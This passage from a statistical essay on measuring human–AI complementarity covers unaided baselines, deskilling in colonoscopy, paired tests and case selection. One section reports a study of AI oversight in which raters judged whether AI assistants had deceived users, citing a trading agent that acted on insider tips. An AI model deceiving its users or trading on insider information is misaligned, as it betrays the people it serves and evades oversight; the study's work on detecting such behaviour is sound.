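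Experts in other settings give the AI more weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final assessments moved on average about halfway from their first judgement to the AI's. In the study's statistical model, the pathologists' own judgement had slightly more weight than the AI's, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. Moving halfway could reflect stubbornness or a sensible compromise between two sources. To measure the effect of committing to a judgement first, a study has to include people who see the AI's output from the start.

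Two studies compared people who decided before seeing the AI's output with people who saw it from the start, and they found opposite effects on agreement with the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who decided first converged on the AI's diagnoses more strongly than those who used it throughout, although accuracy rose by similar amounts. That comparison involved only 11 physicians. The five who decided first were all specialists, while the other six were three specialists and three residents, so seniority may explain the difference. It is hard to predict whether deciding first will make people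 in a new setting agree with the AI more or less. A study in which people decide first is therefore good evidence about workplaces where they will do the same, but weaker evidence about those where the AI's output is on the screen from the start.

### The gain from looking again

People who answer again after seeing the AI's output have also had a second look. They may notice a shadow they missed or correct a slip, and would have done so without the AI. The control is a group that answers, is asked to reconsider with the same time and the same freedom to change the answer, and answers again without seeing the AI's output. The FDA's guidance supports this principle, since the agency asks for a control arm with the same reading method as the arm that uses the program.

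Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns people to the two groups and collects 1,000 decisions from each:

| Group | First answer right | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the AI's output | 700 | 100 | 40 | 760 (76%) |
| Only reconsiders | 700 | 50 | 20 | 730 (73%) |

Accuracy rises by 6 points in the group that sees the AI, but it rises by 3 points in the group that merely looks again. The AI's contribution is the difference:

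$$(76 - 70) - (73 - 70) = 3 \text{ points}$$

The subtraction makes the estimate less precise. If all the decisions are independent, the 95% interval around the AI's 3 points runs from about 0.2 to 5.8. It would be wider if each person made many of the decisions, as people in these studies usually do.

The control also changes the baseline for complementarity. If the AI alone scores 74%, the assisted group's 76% still shows complementarity, because it beats both the AI and people who look twice without help. If those people had scored 77%, it would not. An organisation whose staff have time for only one look might still prefer the 70% baseline, but then it should ask whether staff would do better to use the time they take consulting the AI for a second look.

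### Records from before the AI arrived

Records of decisions people made before they had the AI cost almost nothing to obtain and cover real work instead of an experiment. To use them as the unaided baseline, the evaluator has to assume that nothing else affecting the results changed when the AI was introduced.

Several examples come from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many adenomas were there to find. A change in which patients come for a colonoscopy can therefore be mistaken for a change in skill.

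GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a study that compared American patients from 2015–2019, before AI was common, with patients from 2022–2025. The researchers used *propensity scores*, which summarise recorded characteristics in one number, to pair each patient with a similar one from the other period. Matching can correct for differences in the records, but not for better endoscopes, newly trained staff or unrecorded reasons for the visit. The study included patients aged 45 and over. Recent American guidelines lowered the starting age for screening to 45, so more of the later patients in their late forties may have been healthy people who came for a routine check.

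Several years of earlier records make these problems easier to see. If the detection rate was already rising before a hospital adopted the AI, or rose just as fast in hospitals that never did, the AI probably didn't cause the increase. Changes in patients' ages, reasons for referral or staff also make the AI's effect less certain.

### When the baseline itself moves

Working with an AI can change how people perform without it. In that case, there is more than one "human alone" score, and whether the AI appears to help can depend on which one is used.

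Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for finding polyps, including adenomas, at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
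| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The AI seems to add 2.9 points compared with unaided work in the same months, but the rate with the AI was 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before it arrived. Chance could easily produce either difference. The drop in the unaided rate after the AI arrived is better established, at 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

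Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this drop may also explain part of the benefit found in randomised trials of colonoscopy AI. If endoscopists in those trials switched between working with and without the AI, using it may have lowered the control group's rate. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the baseline rate of endoscopists who have never used it, but once it has the system, it needs their current unaided rate to predict what happens when the system breaks down.

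But the drop comes from a before-and-after comparison, with all the weaknesses of old records. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have found less. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. A heavier workload would lower detection rates with and without the AI, which fits with even the assisted rate being below the earlier unaided rate.

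Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. This distinction matters less to an evaluator, because if the AI changed their habits, it still changed the baseline of how they perform without it.

The patients also changed, with the later ones slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62) and more often male (45%, up from 38%). Endoscopists find more adenomas in men and far more in people over 60, so the change in sex would raise the detection rate and the change in age would lower it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the visit, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. They also acknowledge that the large falls at centres with high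 initial rates, such as the 12.1-point fall at the centre that began at 39.7%, may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the share was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly, although the data don't rule out a moderate loss.

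The two results are compatible if the effect is temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days when they worked unaided, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. But two other changes could have hidden a loss of skill in the less experienced Norwegian group. About 17 months separated their first and last phases, long enough for ordinary learning to improve their performance. The share of their patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom they found fewer polyps, also fell from 26% to 15%.

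In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off. This would show whether performance without AI is changing over time, but not why. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

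A comparison group at other sites deals with both problems, because its members work through the same months without regular exposure to the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study with a similar design, which compared 269 endoscopists at 42 randomly selected US veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 547 at 97 control facilities. Detection rose significantly with the AI at all skill levels. This design needs many sites, and records from before the devices arrived would strengthen it by showing whether the two sets of facilities had similar detection rates to begin with.

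### People who won't work without the AI

Once people rely on a tool, some refuse to work without it, even for a study. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. Its study measured time rather than accuracy, but any study with an unaided condition can have the same problem.

In its first experiment, in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. This time the returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones were 4% faster, though both intervals included zero.

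METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people choosier. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when METR banned AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks.

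If a developer never submits a task, it is removed before randomisation. The comparison remains fair for the remaining tasks, but it no longer covers the work where AI may help most. If a developer instead abandons a task after learning that AI is banned, it is removed only from the group working without AI, so the two groups are no longer alike.

In an accuracy study, the evaluator can calculate how much abandoned cases could change the result. Suppose people complete all 100 cases with an AI and get 78 right. Without it, they complete only 80 of another 100 and get 60 right. Among completed cases, unaided accuracy is 75%, so the AI appears to add 3 points. But people could have got anywhere from none to all of the 20 abandoned cases right, so unaided accuracy across all 100 is between 60% and 80%. The AI's effect therefore lies between a gain of 18 points and a loss of 2. Nobody knows how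 many cases people never submitted, so the evaluator can't calculate such a range for them and can only ask participants what they held back, as METR did.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the unaided condition. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which ones to submit, but the tasks would be less realistic than work on their own projects. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also reduce the selection of tasks. However, anyone assigned to the unaided group would have to work without AI for the whole study, so METR expects even more of the keenest AI users to decline to take part.

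## Scoring everyone on the same cases

A hospital has to score its radiologists and the program on the same scans, and keep the result for each scan, to find out whether they make the same mistakes. This method is known as *paired evaluation*. The overlap in their mistakes determines how much each could correct the other. If the hospital instead used a good record of the radiologists' unaided decisions on last year's scans and tested the program on this year's, both averages would be fair as long as the scans were equally hard, but the hospital could not tell from them how much the mistakes overlap. Pairing also makes it easier to tell a small gain from chance.

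### What two accuracy scores leave open

Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 80 right. These scores are compatible with very different patterns of errors:

| | Human right only where the AI is right | Errors independent | No case defeats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Only the human right | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 6 | 0 |
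| **Oracle score** | **80** | **94** | **100** |

The *oracle score* is the accuracy of a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever the person or the AI gave one. Both can be right on anywhere from 50 to 70 cases, so the oracle score can be anywhere from 80 to 100. It is 80 if the person is right only where the AI is right, because the person then can't correct any of the AI's errors, and 100 if at least one of them is right on every case.

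*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a general formula for these limits in terms of correlation. If the person is 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the correlation between their right and wrong answers must lie between −0.33 and 0.76. It can't reach 1 because the person makes more errors than the AI.

### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity*, $\Omega$, as the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk*, $R$, as the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong. If a selector replaces the AI's answer with the human's, it corrects an error in the opportunity cases and introduces one in the risk cases.

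Let $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ be the accuracy of the human and the AI. The oracle is right wherever the AI is right and also in the opportunity cases. Equally, it is right wherever the human is right and also in the risk cases. The oracle score is therefore

$$O = p_{AI} + \Omega = p_H + R$$

The oracle's gain is $\Omega$ over the AI and $R$ over the human. Its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these:

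$$O - \max(p_H,\, p_{AI}) = \min(\Omega,\, R)$$

Both quantities shrink by the same amount when errors overlap. Let $C$ be the share of cases that both get wrong, minus the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Then

$$\Omega = p_H(1-p_{AI}) - C \qquad\qquad R = p_{AI}(1-p_H) - C$$

In the 25-case example from Hemmer and colleagues, the risk is 10 cases and the opportunity is 8, so the oracle gets 8 more cases right than the AI. Hemmer and colleagues call these 8 cases the "inherent" potential of the pair. They call the 5 cases that both get wrong the "collaborative" potential, because the pair can solve them only by finding an answer that neither gave alone. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses a malignant tumour, the program finds no tumour, and the tumour is in fact benign. Choosing between their answers can't help, but the radiologist might reach the right diagnosis after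 seeing which part of the scan the program relied on. An assisted human could therefore beat the oracle score.

### Why the oracle score can be out of reach

The oracle score counts a question as correct whenever at least one predictor answers it correctly, but a real selector has to choose between answers without knowing which is right. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on 16% of questions (0.4 × 0.4), so the oracle score is 84%.

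The two people agree on 52% of questions: both are right on 36% of all questions and both are wrong on 16%. They disagree on the other 48%, where each is right half the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct and neither person is better at one than the other, there is no way to tell from their answers who is right when they disagree. The best rule is then to accept their shared answer when they agree and pick either answer when they don't, which is right on 36% + 24% = 60% of questions. The oracle gains 24 points because one person is right in every disagreement, but no rule can achieve any of that gain without more information.

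Even random guessing can raise an oracle score. If an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, coin flips will give the right answer to about half of the questions it gets wrong, which raises the oracle score to about 90%. A large gap between the AI's score and the oracle score is therefore weak evidence that people have anything to contribute.

For a real selector, accuracy is

$$p_{AI} + (\text{share of cases corrected}) - (\text{share of cases spoiled})$$

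A combining rule needs a signal that separates opportunity cases from risk cases to improve on the AI. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with merged answers, the model scored 68.9% and the opportunity was 8.9%, so the oracle score was 77.8%, but their rule gained only 0.4 points over the model. Judging by their accuracy figures, the risk was about 28%, so a rule that switched to the human answer at random would have spoiled about three answers for each one it corrected. The model's confidence could not separate these cases well because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

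### A paired study of AI oversight

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a paired evaluation of AI oversight (checking AI systems for mistakes and harmful behaviour). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. These people judged, for example, whether an AI assistant had deceived its user, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI models made many mistakes, so the results may not apply to oversight in general.

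For each item, they compared the most common answer of three raters with the most common of five answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Their results imply the following joint table:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Raters wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The opportunity was 12.7%, which gives an oracle score of 78.0%. If the errors had been independent and the accuracies the same, the opportunity would have been about 21.7%, so shared errors reduced it by about two-fifths. Some of this overlap probably comes from items that are hard for everyone.

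Shi and colleagues made the same comparison with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found an opportunity of 13.2% and an oracle score of 76.6%. They also paired the two models with each other, which controls for the benefit of a second opinion. On the test items, the oracle score was 74.9% for the two models, but 78.1% to 79.1% for raters paired with either model. The models' errors were also more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than with the raters' errors (0.41). Raters were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, so a less accurate judge can complement a model better than a more accurate one.

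#### Merging the answers

The merging rules captured very little of this opportunity. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each of which combined a dataset, a measure of AI confidence, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of people with a model. For each configuration, they kept whichever rule did best on the test items, which biases the results in the rules' favor. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source.

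Some rules did better across all 3,163 test items. One compared agreement among the three raters with agreement among the AI's five answers, and used the side with more agreement. With unassisted raters and Sonnet, it scored 0.9 points above Sonnet's 67.0%, and the interval around the gain excluded zero. The oracle would have gained about 12 points.

The pooled result looks better partly because its benchmark is lower. Its benchmark is Sonnet on every dataset, while the average over 260 configurations uses the better source in each configuration. Judging from the published accuracies, choosing the better of Sonnet and the raters for each dataset in hindsight would have scored about 68.1%, compared with 68.0% for the best pooled rule for this pairing. The rule may therefore do little more than select the better source for each kind of task.

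Confidence was again a weak guide to which answers were right. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, chance would favor the right one 50% of the time. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%. Agreement among the raters did a little worse, at 64%. When the self-agreement rule combined the raters with Gemini, it made 86 of the 418 available corrections. But its net gain was only about 27 items, so it must also have replaced nearly 60 right answers with wrong ones.

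Better signals may exist for particular tasks. On one dataset, raters and models judged whether each of several answers to questions about culture was true or false. Among the questions where Sonnet and the raters disagreed, the raters were right on 96 and Sonnet on 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one answer true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one answer true, it was right on 133 and the raters on 20. A rule that used the raters' answer only when Sonnet had marked several as true would have got 73 more questions right than Sonnet alone, a gain of about 6 percentage points. Shi and colleagues found this pattern after seeing the correct answers, so the rule would need a test on new questions. The pattern also has an obvious explanation, since 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true answer. Telling Sonnet this might have fixed many of the same errors without the raters.

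#### What happened when people had help

Shi and colleagues also collected judgements from assisted raters. Some saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked with Gemini, which split each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | Accuracy where Gemini was wrong |
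|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 62.5% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Raters with Sonnet's three answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Raters with Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but assisted raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Where the AI was right, they were 7.3 points more accurate with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points more accurate with Gemini's. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini. Two separate accuracy scores would not have shown this change.

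In one item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The correct answer was "not deceptive", which all three unassisted raters chose. Sonnet listed both possible answers but gave a stronger argument for "deceptive", which all three assisted raters chose. More generally, when the answer Sonnet supported most strongly was wrong but another on its list was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On the deception dataset, they did so in only 11% of the responses that chose an answer from the list.

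Xu and colleagues had found a similar pattern. They showed people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it was least confident, and human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The rise was 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. The assisted people scored slightly higher than the AI's 37.7%, but that lead amounts to less than one of the 122 test questions.

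One combination in the oversight study was complementary by the usual definition. On the test items, groups of three raters with Gemini's help scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone and 64.6% for unassisted groups. But individual raters with the same help averaged only about 63.7%, so the groups' lead over Gemini may come from letting three people vote. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, so an organisation with access to both models would have had little reason to choose this combination.

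Shi and colleagues state that their comparisons of assisted and unassisted raters do not identify causal effects. They recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't establish that assignment was random, so the people in one condition may have been better at the task. This problem does not affect the opportunity for unassisted raters, because calculating it requires no comparison between conditions.

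They also describe two mistakes that nearly distorted the results. On a dataset of factual questions, older data was mistakenly included in the unassisted condition, which then had about 7.3 answers per question, compared with about 3.2 in the assisted conditions. Because larger groups vote more accurately, this imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On the culture dataset, the software that read people's answers rejected 25.8% of unassisted responses over formatting, but only 0.08% of responses from people with Gemini's help. This error produced most of the apparent benefit of that help. Scoring everyone on the same cases is therefore not enough if the groups differ in size or if one group's answers go missing.

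### Testing a gain over one baseline

Suppose an evaluator scores a combination and the AI alone on the same 500 cases. The AI gets 400 right and the combination gets 420. The combination is right on 40 cases that the AI gets wrong, and wrong on 20 that the AI gets right. Its net gain is 20 cases out of 500, or 4 percentage points.

With $b$ wins, $c$ losses and $n$ cases, the standard error of the gain is

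$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error here is about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.0. If the evaluator had instead scored the combination and the AI on separate sets of 500 cases, the standard error would be about 2.4 points and the interval would run from −0.8 to 8.8, so the same accuracies would no longer be good evidence of a gain.

Pairing helps because differences in case difficulty mostly cancel out. With separate sets, the evaluator would need about 1,240 cases in each to match the precision of 500 paired cases. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as a paired one.

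#### McNemar's test

*McNemar's test* checks whether wins outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. Cases that both predictors get right or both get wrong don't count, because they don't show which is better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version, which works as follows.

1. Count the wins and losses. Here there are 40 wins and 20 losses.
2. Assume that the combination and the AI are equally accurate. Each of the 60 cases is then as likely to be a win as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin.
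3. Calculate how often 60 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction. The answer is about 1.3% of the time, so the *p*-value is 0.013.

A common approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies to a similar comparison, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For 40 wins and 20 losses, this is 361/60, or about 6.0, which gives a *p*-value of 0.014. The exact version is safer when there are few wins and losses or when the result is borderline. In Kotawala's example with 10,042 questions, one approximation gave a *p*-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054.

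The *p*-value does not measure how useful a combination is. Forty wins and 20 losses give the same *p*-value whether the evaluator scored 500 cases or 50,000, but the gain is 4 percentage points with 500 cases and only 0.04 with 50,000. The evaluator should also report the size of the gain and its interval.

#### How many cases a study needs

Small gains require very large studies. Kotawala uses a standard formula for the number of paired cases needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ at the 5% level:

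$$N^\star \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the case-by-case differences, which is roughly the share of cases that are wins or losses. If that share is 12%, as in the example, the study needs about 580 cases to detect a gain of 4 points, and about 9,400 to detect a gain of 1 point.

Xu and colleagues found a 0.4-point gain from merging answers, which is a net gain of four questions out of 952. In the most favorable case, where merging gained four questions and lost none, the exact two-sided *p*-value would be 0.125, so a net gain of four could not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

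These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. In the oversight study, 800 items about people's preferred replies came from only 172 families of conversations. A model that misreads one conversation may get several items wrong, so these 800 items contain less information than 800 unrelated ones. Kotawala compared neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard and found that 4 of 9 comparisons had too few questions. Adjusting for questions from the same subject raised the number to 6.

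*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired testing to related questions and to more than two models. The number of tests grows quickly as systems are added, and ten systems already make 45 pairs to test. Even if none of the systems differed, we would expect about two of these tests to give a *p*-value below 0.05. An evaluator who tries many merging rules has the same problem and needs either a stricter threshold or a single rule chosen in advance.

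### Passing a test against each baseline

Complementarity requires a gain over both the human alone and the machine alone, and medical researchers have long had to test drug combinations in the same way. The FDA's *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans* requires each drug in a combined product to contribute to the claimed effects. The agency's draft guidance, *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025), recommends randomised trials that compare the combination with each drug alone and, where the usual treatment is something else, with that treatment too.

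The standard method is the *min test*, which Laska and Meisner developed in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best* (1989) to compare one treatment with several others. For human–AI combinations, it works as follows.

1. Test whether the combination is better than the human alone, at a one-sided level such as 2.5%.
2. Test whether it is better than the AI alone, at the same level.
3. Claim complementarity only if it passes both tests.

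The min test doesn't need the stricter threshold that is usually applied when running two tests to offset the extra chance of a false positive. If the claim of complementarity is false, the combination is no better than at least one of the baselines. The evaluator can then make a false claim only by getting a false positive against that baseline, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

*Testing multiple dose combinations in clinical trials* (Saha, Brannath and Bornkamp, 2019) describes the worst case, in which the combination is exactly as good as one component and far better than the other. An assisted human who copies a much stronger AI comes close to this. The combination is almost certain to pass the test against the unaided human, so protection against a false claim depends almost entirely on the test against the AI.

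Suppose the combination in the earlier example also wins 90 cases and loses 40 against the human alone. The one-sided *p*-values are below 0.0001 against the human and about 0.007 against the AI. The *p*-value for the claim of complementarity is the larger one, 0.007, so the strong result against the human can't make up for a weaker one against the AI.

The min test misses more real gains than a single test would. If the combination has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing both is between 60% and 80%. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of establishing complementarity therefore has to plan for more cases than either test needs alone.

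On the household-robot tasks in the oversight study, the best rule for merging individual raters' answers with Sonnet's scored 83.7%. This was 5.4 points above Sonnet alone, with an interval that excluded zero. But the raters alone scored 82.9%, only 0.8 points less than the rule, and Shi and colleagues do not report a test of that difference. The result is good evidence of an improvement over Sonnet, but not of complementarity, which also requires an improvement over the raters.

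### Why the better of two noisy scores is too high

It may seem simpler to take the higher of the two baseline scores and compare the combination with that. The trouble is that the higher score has probably also been luckier. Writing $a$ and $h$ for the measured scores of the AI and the human, we have

$$\max(a, h) = \frac{a+h}{2} + \frac{|a-h|}{2}$$

The first term is right on average. But even if the two are equally accurate, chance will make one of them score higher, so the second term is positive on average when it should be zero. If the difference between the scores follows a bell curve with standard error $\tau$, the higher score is too high by about $0.4\tau$ on average.

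Suppose the human and the AI both have a true accuracy of 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of cases. With 500 cases, $\tau$ is 2 points, so the higher of their two scores averages about 80.8%. A combination with a true accuracy of 80.5% would score slightly below that on average, even though it is more accurate than either of them. The bias shrinks as the number of cases grows, and it almost disappears when one source is much more accurate than the other.

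This bias works against complementarity, but picking the best of several combinations creates a bias in its favour. Both affect the oversight study's average result of −0.3 points. For each configuration, the benchmark was the better of two measured scores, which made the merging rules look worse. Shi and colleagues also used the test items to pick the best rule, which had the opposite effect. It is unclear from the average which bias was larger, but neither is likely to hide gains close to what the oracle could achieve.

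An evaluator who tests the combination separately against the human and machine baselines doesn't have to pick the better baseline. The evaluator can also choose the merging rule on one set of cases and score it once on another, which avoids the bias from picking the best combination.

### Uncertainty about people as well as cases

McNemar's test accounts for chance in which cases the evaluator used. It treats the people as fixed, so it suits a hospital that wants to know how its current radiologists would do on new scans. A company that sells the program to other hospitals needs to know how other radiologists would do, and the study's estimate of that also depends on which radiologists took part.

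Suppose 20 people each judge the same 100 cases and are right 75% of the time on average. Between people, accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between cases it varies with a standard deviation of 30 points. If we treat the 2,000 judgements as independent, the standard error of the average is about 1 point. But 20 people provide only 20 samples of human skill, and 100 cases provide only 100 samples of difficulty. With $P$ people and $K$ cases, the variance of the average is

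$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_K^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PK}$$

where $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between people, $\sigma_K^2$ the variance between cases and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance that remains. This gives a standard error of 3.8 points, almost four times as large.

An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty without a formula by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the study's own data and watching how much the result changes. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studies a version for data with both rows and columns, such as people and cases:

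1. Draw as many people as there were in the study, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw the cases in the same way, independently of the people.
3. Keep every judgement in which a drawn person judged a drawn case. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the rule for repeats: if a person appears twice and a case three times, that person's judgement of that case counts six times.
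4. Recalculate the scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the combination, along with the gain over each baseline.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the gains is the interval.

If someone did not judge a case in the study, that combination of person and case stays empty. Using the same drawn cases for every decision-maker preserves the benefit of pairing. When the same people worked with and without the AI, the evaluator should keep each person's two sets of judgements together, so that differences in skill cancel out too.

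Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap can be exactly right for data of this kind. Drawing people and cases independently makes the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it far too narrow. In the example above, the method would give a standard error of about 4.0 points instead of 3.8. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two sources of variation. An evaluator could use this to include repeated runs of the AI as a third source, since its answers may also vary.

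Shi and colleagues used Owen's method for individual raters' scores, but for groups of three they resampled only the items. The difference is clearest on a small dataset about bias, where 13 people provided the unassisted ratings. Groups and individuals both averaged 37.9% on its 58 test items. The interval ran from 26% to 50% for groups and from 24% to 55% for individuals, whose interval also allowed for a different choice of people.

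One gain from merging remained clear after this wider allowance for chance. On questions that required searching for facts, individual raters averaged 71.2%, Sonnet scored 81.2%, and the best rule for merging their answers scored 85.8%. The interval around the gain over Sonnet excluded zero. Shi and colleagues used the test items to pick the best of three rules, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. Gemini alone scored 89.2% on these questions, so the combination was complementary with respect to Sonnet but still worse than another available model.

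More cases can't make up for too few people. In the example with 20 people, differences in skill alone contribute 2.2 points to the standard error, even if everyone judges a million cases. For the household-robot tasks in the oversight study, 11 people provided all the unassisted ratings, about 175 each, on 640 items. To estimate how well other raters would do on those tasks, recruiting another 11 people would help more than writing another 640 items.

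## How the choice of cases can create or hide complementarity

The way researchers choose cases can make a study misleading, even if it scores everyone on the same cases, records every correct answer and has no outcomes missing because of an earlier decision. If a hospital tests its radiologists and its program only on scans that the program tends to misread, the program looks worse than it is and the radiologists have more errors to correct. Scoring everyone on the same scans doesn't fix this, because the whole set is unusual.

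### Keeping only what the AI finds hard

Researchers have good reason to look for hard tasks, since nobody can improve much on an AI that is nearly always right. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected more candidate datasets for being too easy than for any other reason.

This kind of screening also raises the apparent potential of a combination. If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and people would correct 50 of its 100 errors, a perfect selector could add 5 points to the AI's score. If researchers then drop 600 of the questions that the AI gets right, its score falls from 90% to 75% and the perfect selector's gain rises to 12.5 points, even though the gain still comes from the same 50 questions.

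Taken to the extreme, the same filter hides complementarity. If researchers keep only the cases the AI got wrong, the AI can never correct a human error, so no rule that picks one of the two answers can beat the human alone.

Filtering question by question adds another problem, because an AI's answers vary between runs. In a second invented test of 1,000 questions, the AI always gets 700 right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time, so it averages 80%. Researchers run it once and keep the questions it got wrong, which are the 100 it always misses and about 100 of those it gets right half the time. On a fresh run, it gets about 50 of the second group right.

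| | All 1,000 questions | 200 kept questions, first run | 200 kept questions, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| Human alone | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Person who copies the fresh answers | 80% | – | 25% |

The rise from 0% to 25% is regression to the mean. The AI doesn't return to 80% because the kept questions really are harder for it.

Suppose the researchers use the first run as the AI baseline but show people the answers from the fresh run. Someone who copies every answer scores 25%, which beats both the human alone at 20% and the AI's recorded 0%. The study would report complementarity even though the person added nothing to the fresh run, which also scores 25%.

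Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used this kind of filter to build the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam*. They collected 2,500 very difficult academic questions, rejecting any that leading AI models answered correctly. They acknowledge that this design partly explains the models' low scores. When they retested the models, the scores were above zero, which they attribute to randomness in the answers.

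Running the AI again removes the effect of luck from its baseline, but the questions are still unusually hard. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) dealt with both issues when choosing benchmarks to compare OpenAI models. It tested 30 questions from each of 11 candidate benchmarks and excluded these trial answers from the main analysis. It also limits its conclusions to benchmarks on which the models still have room to change.

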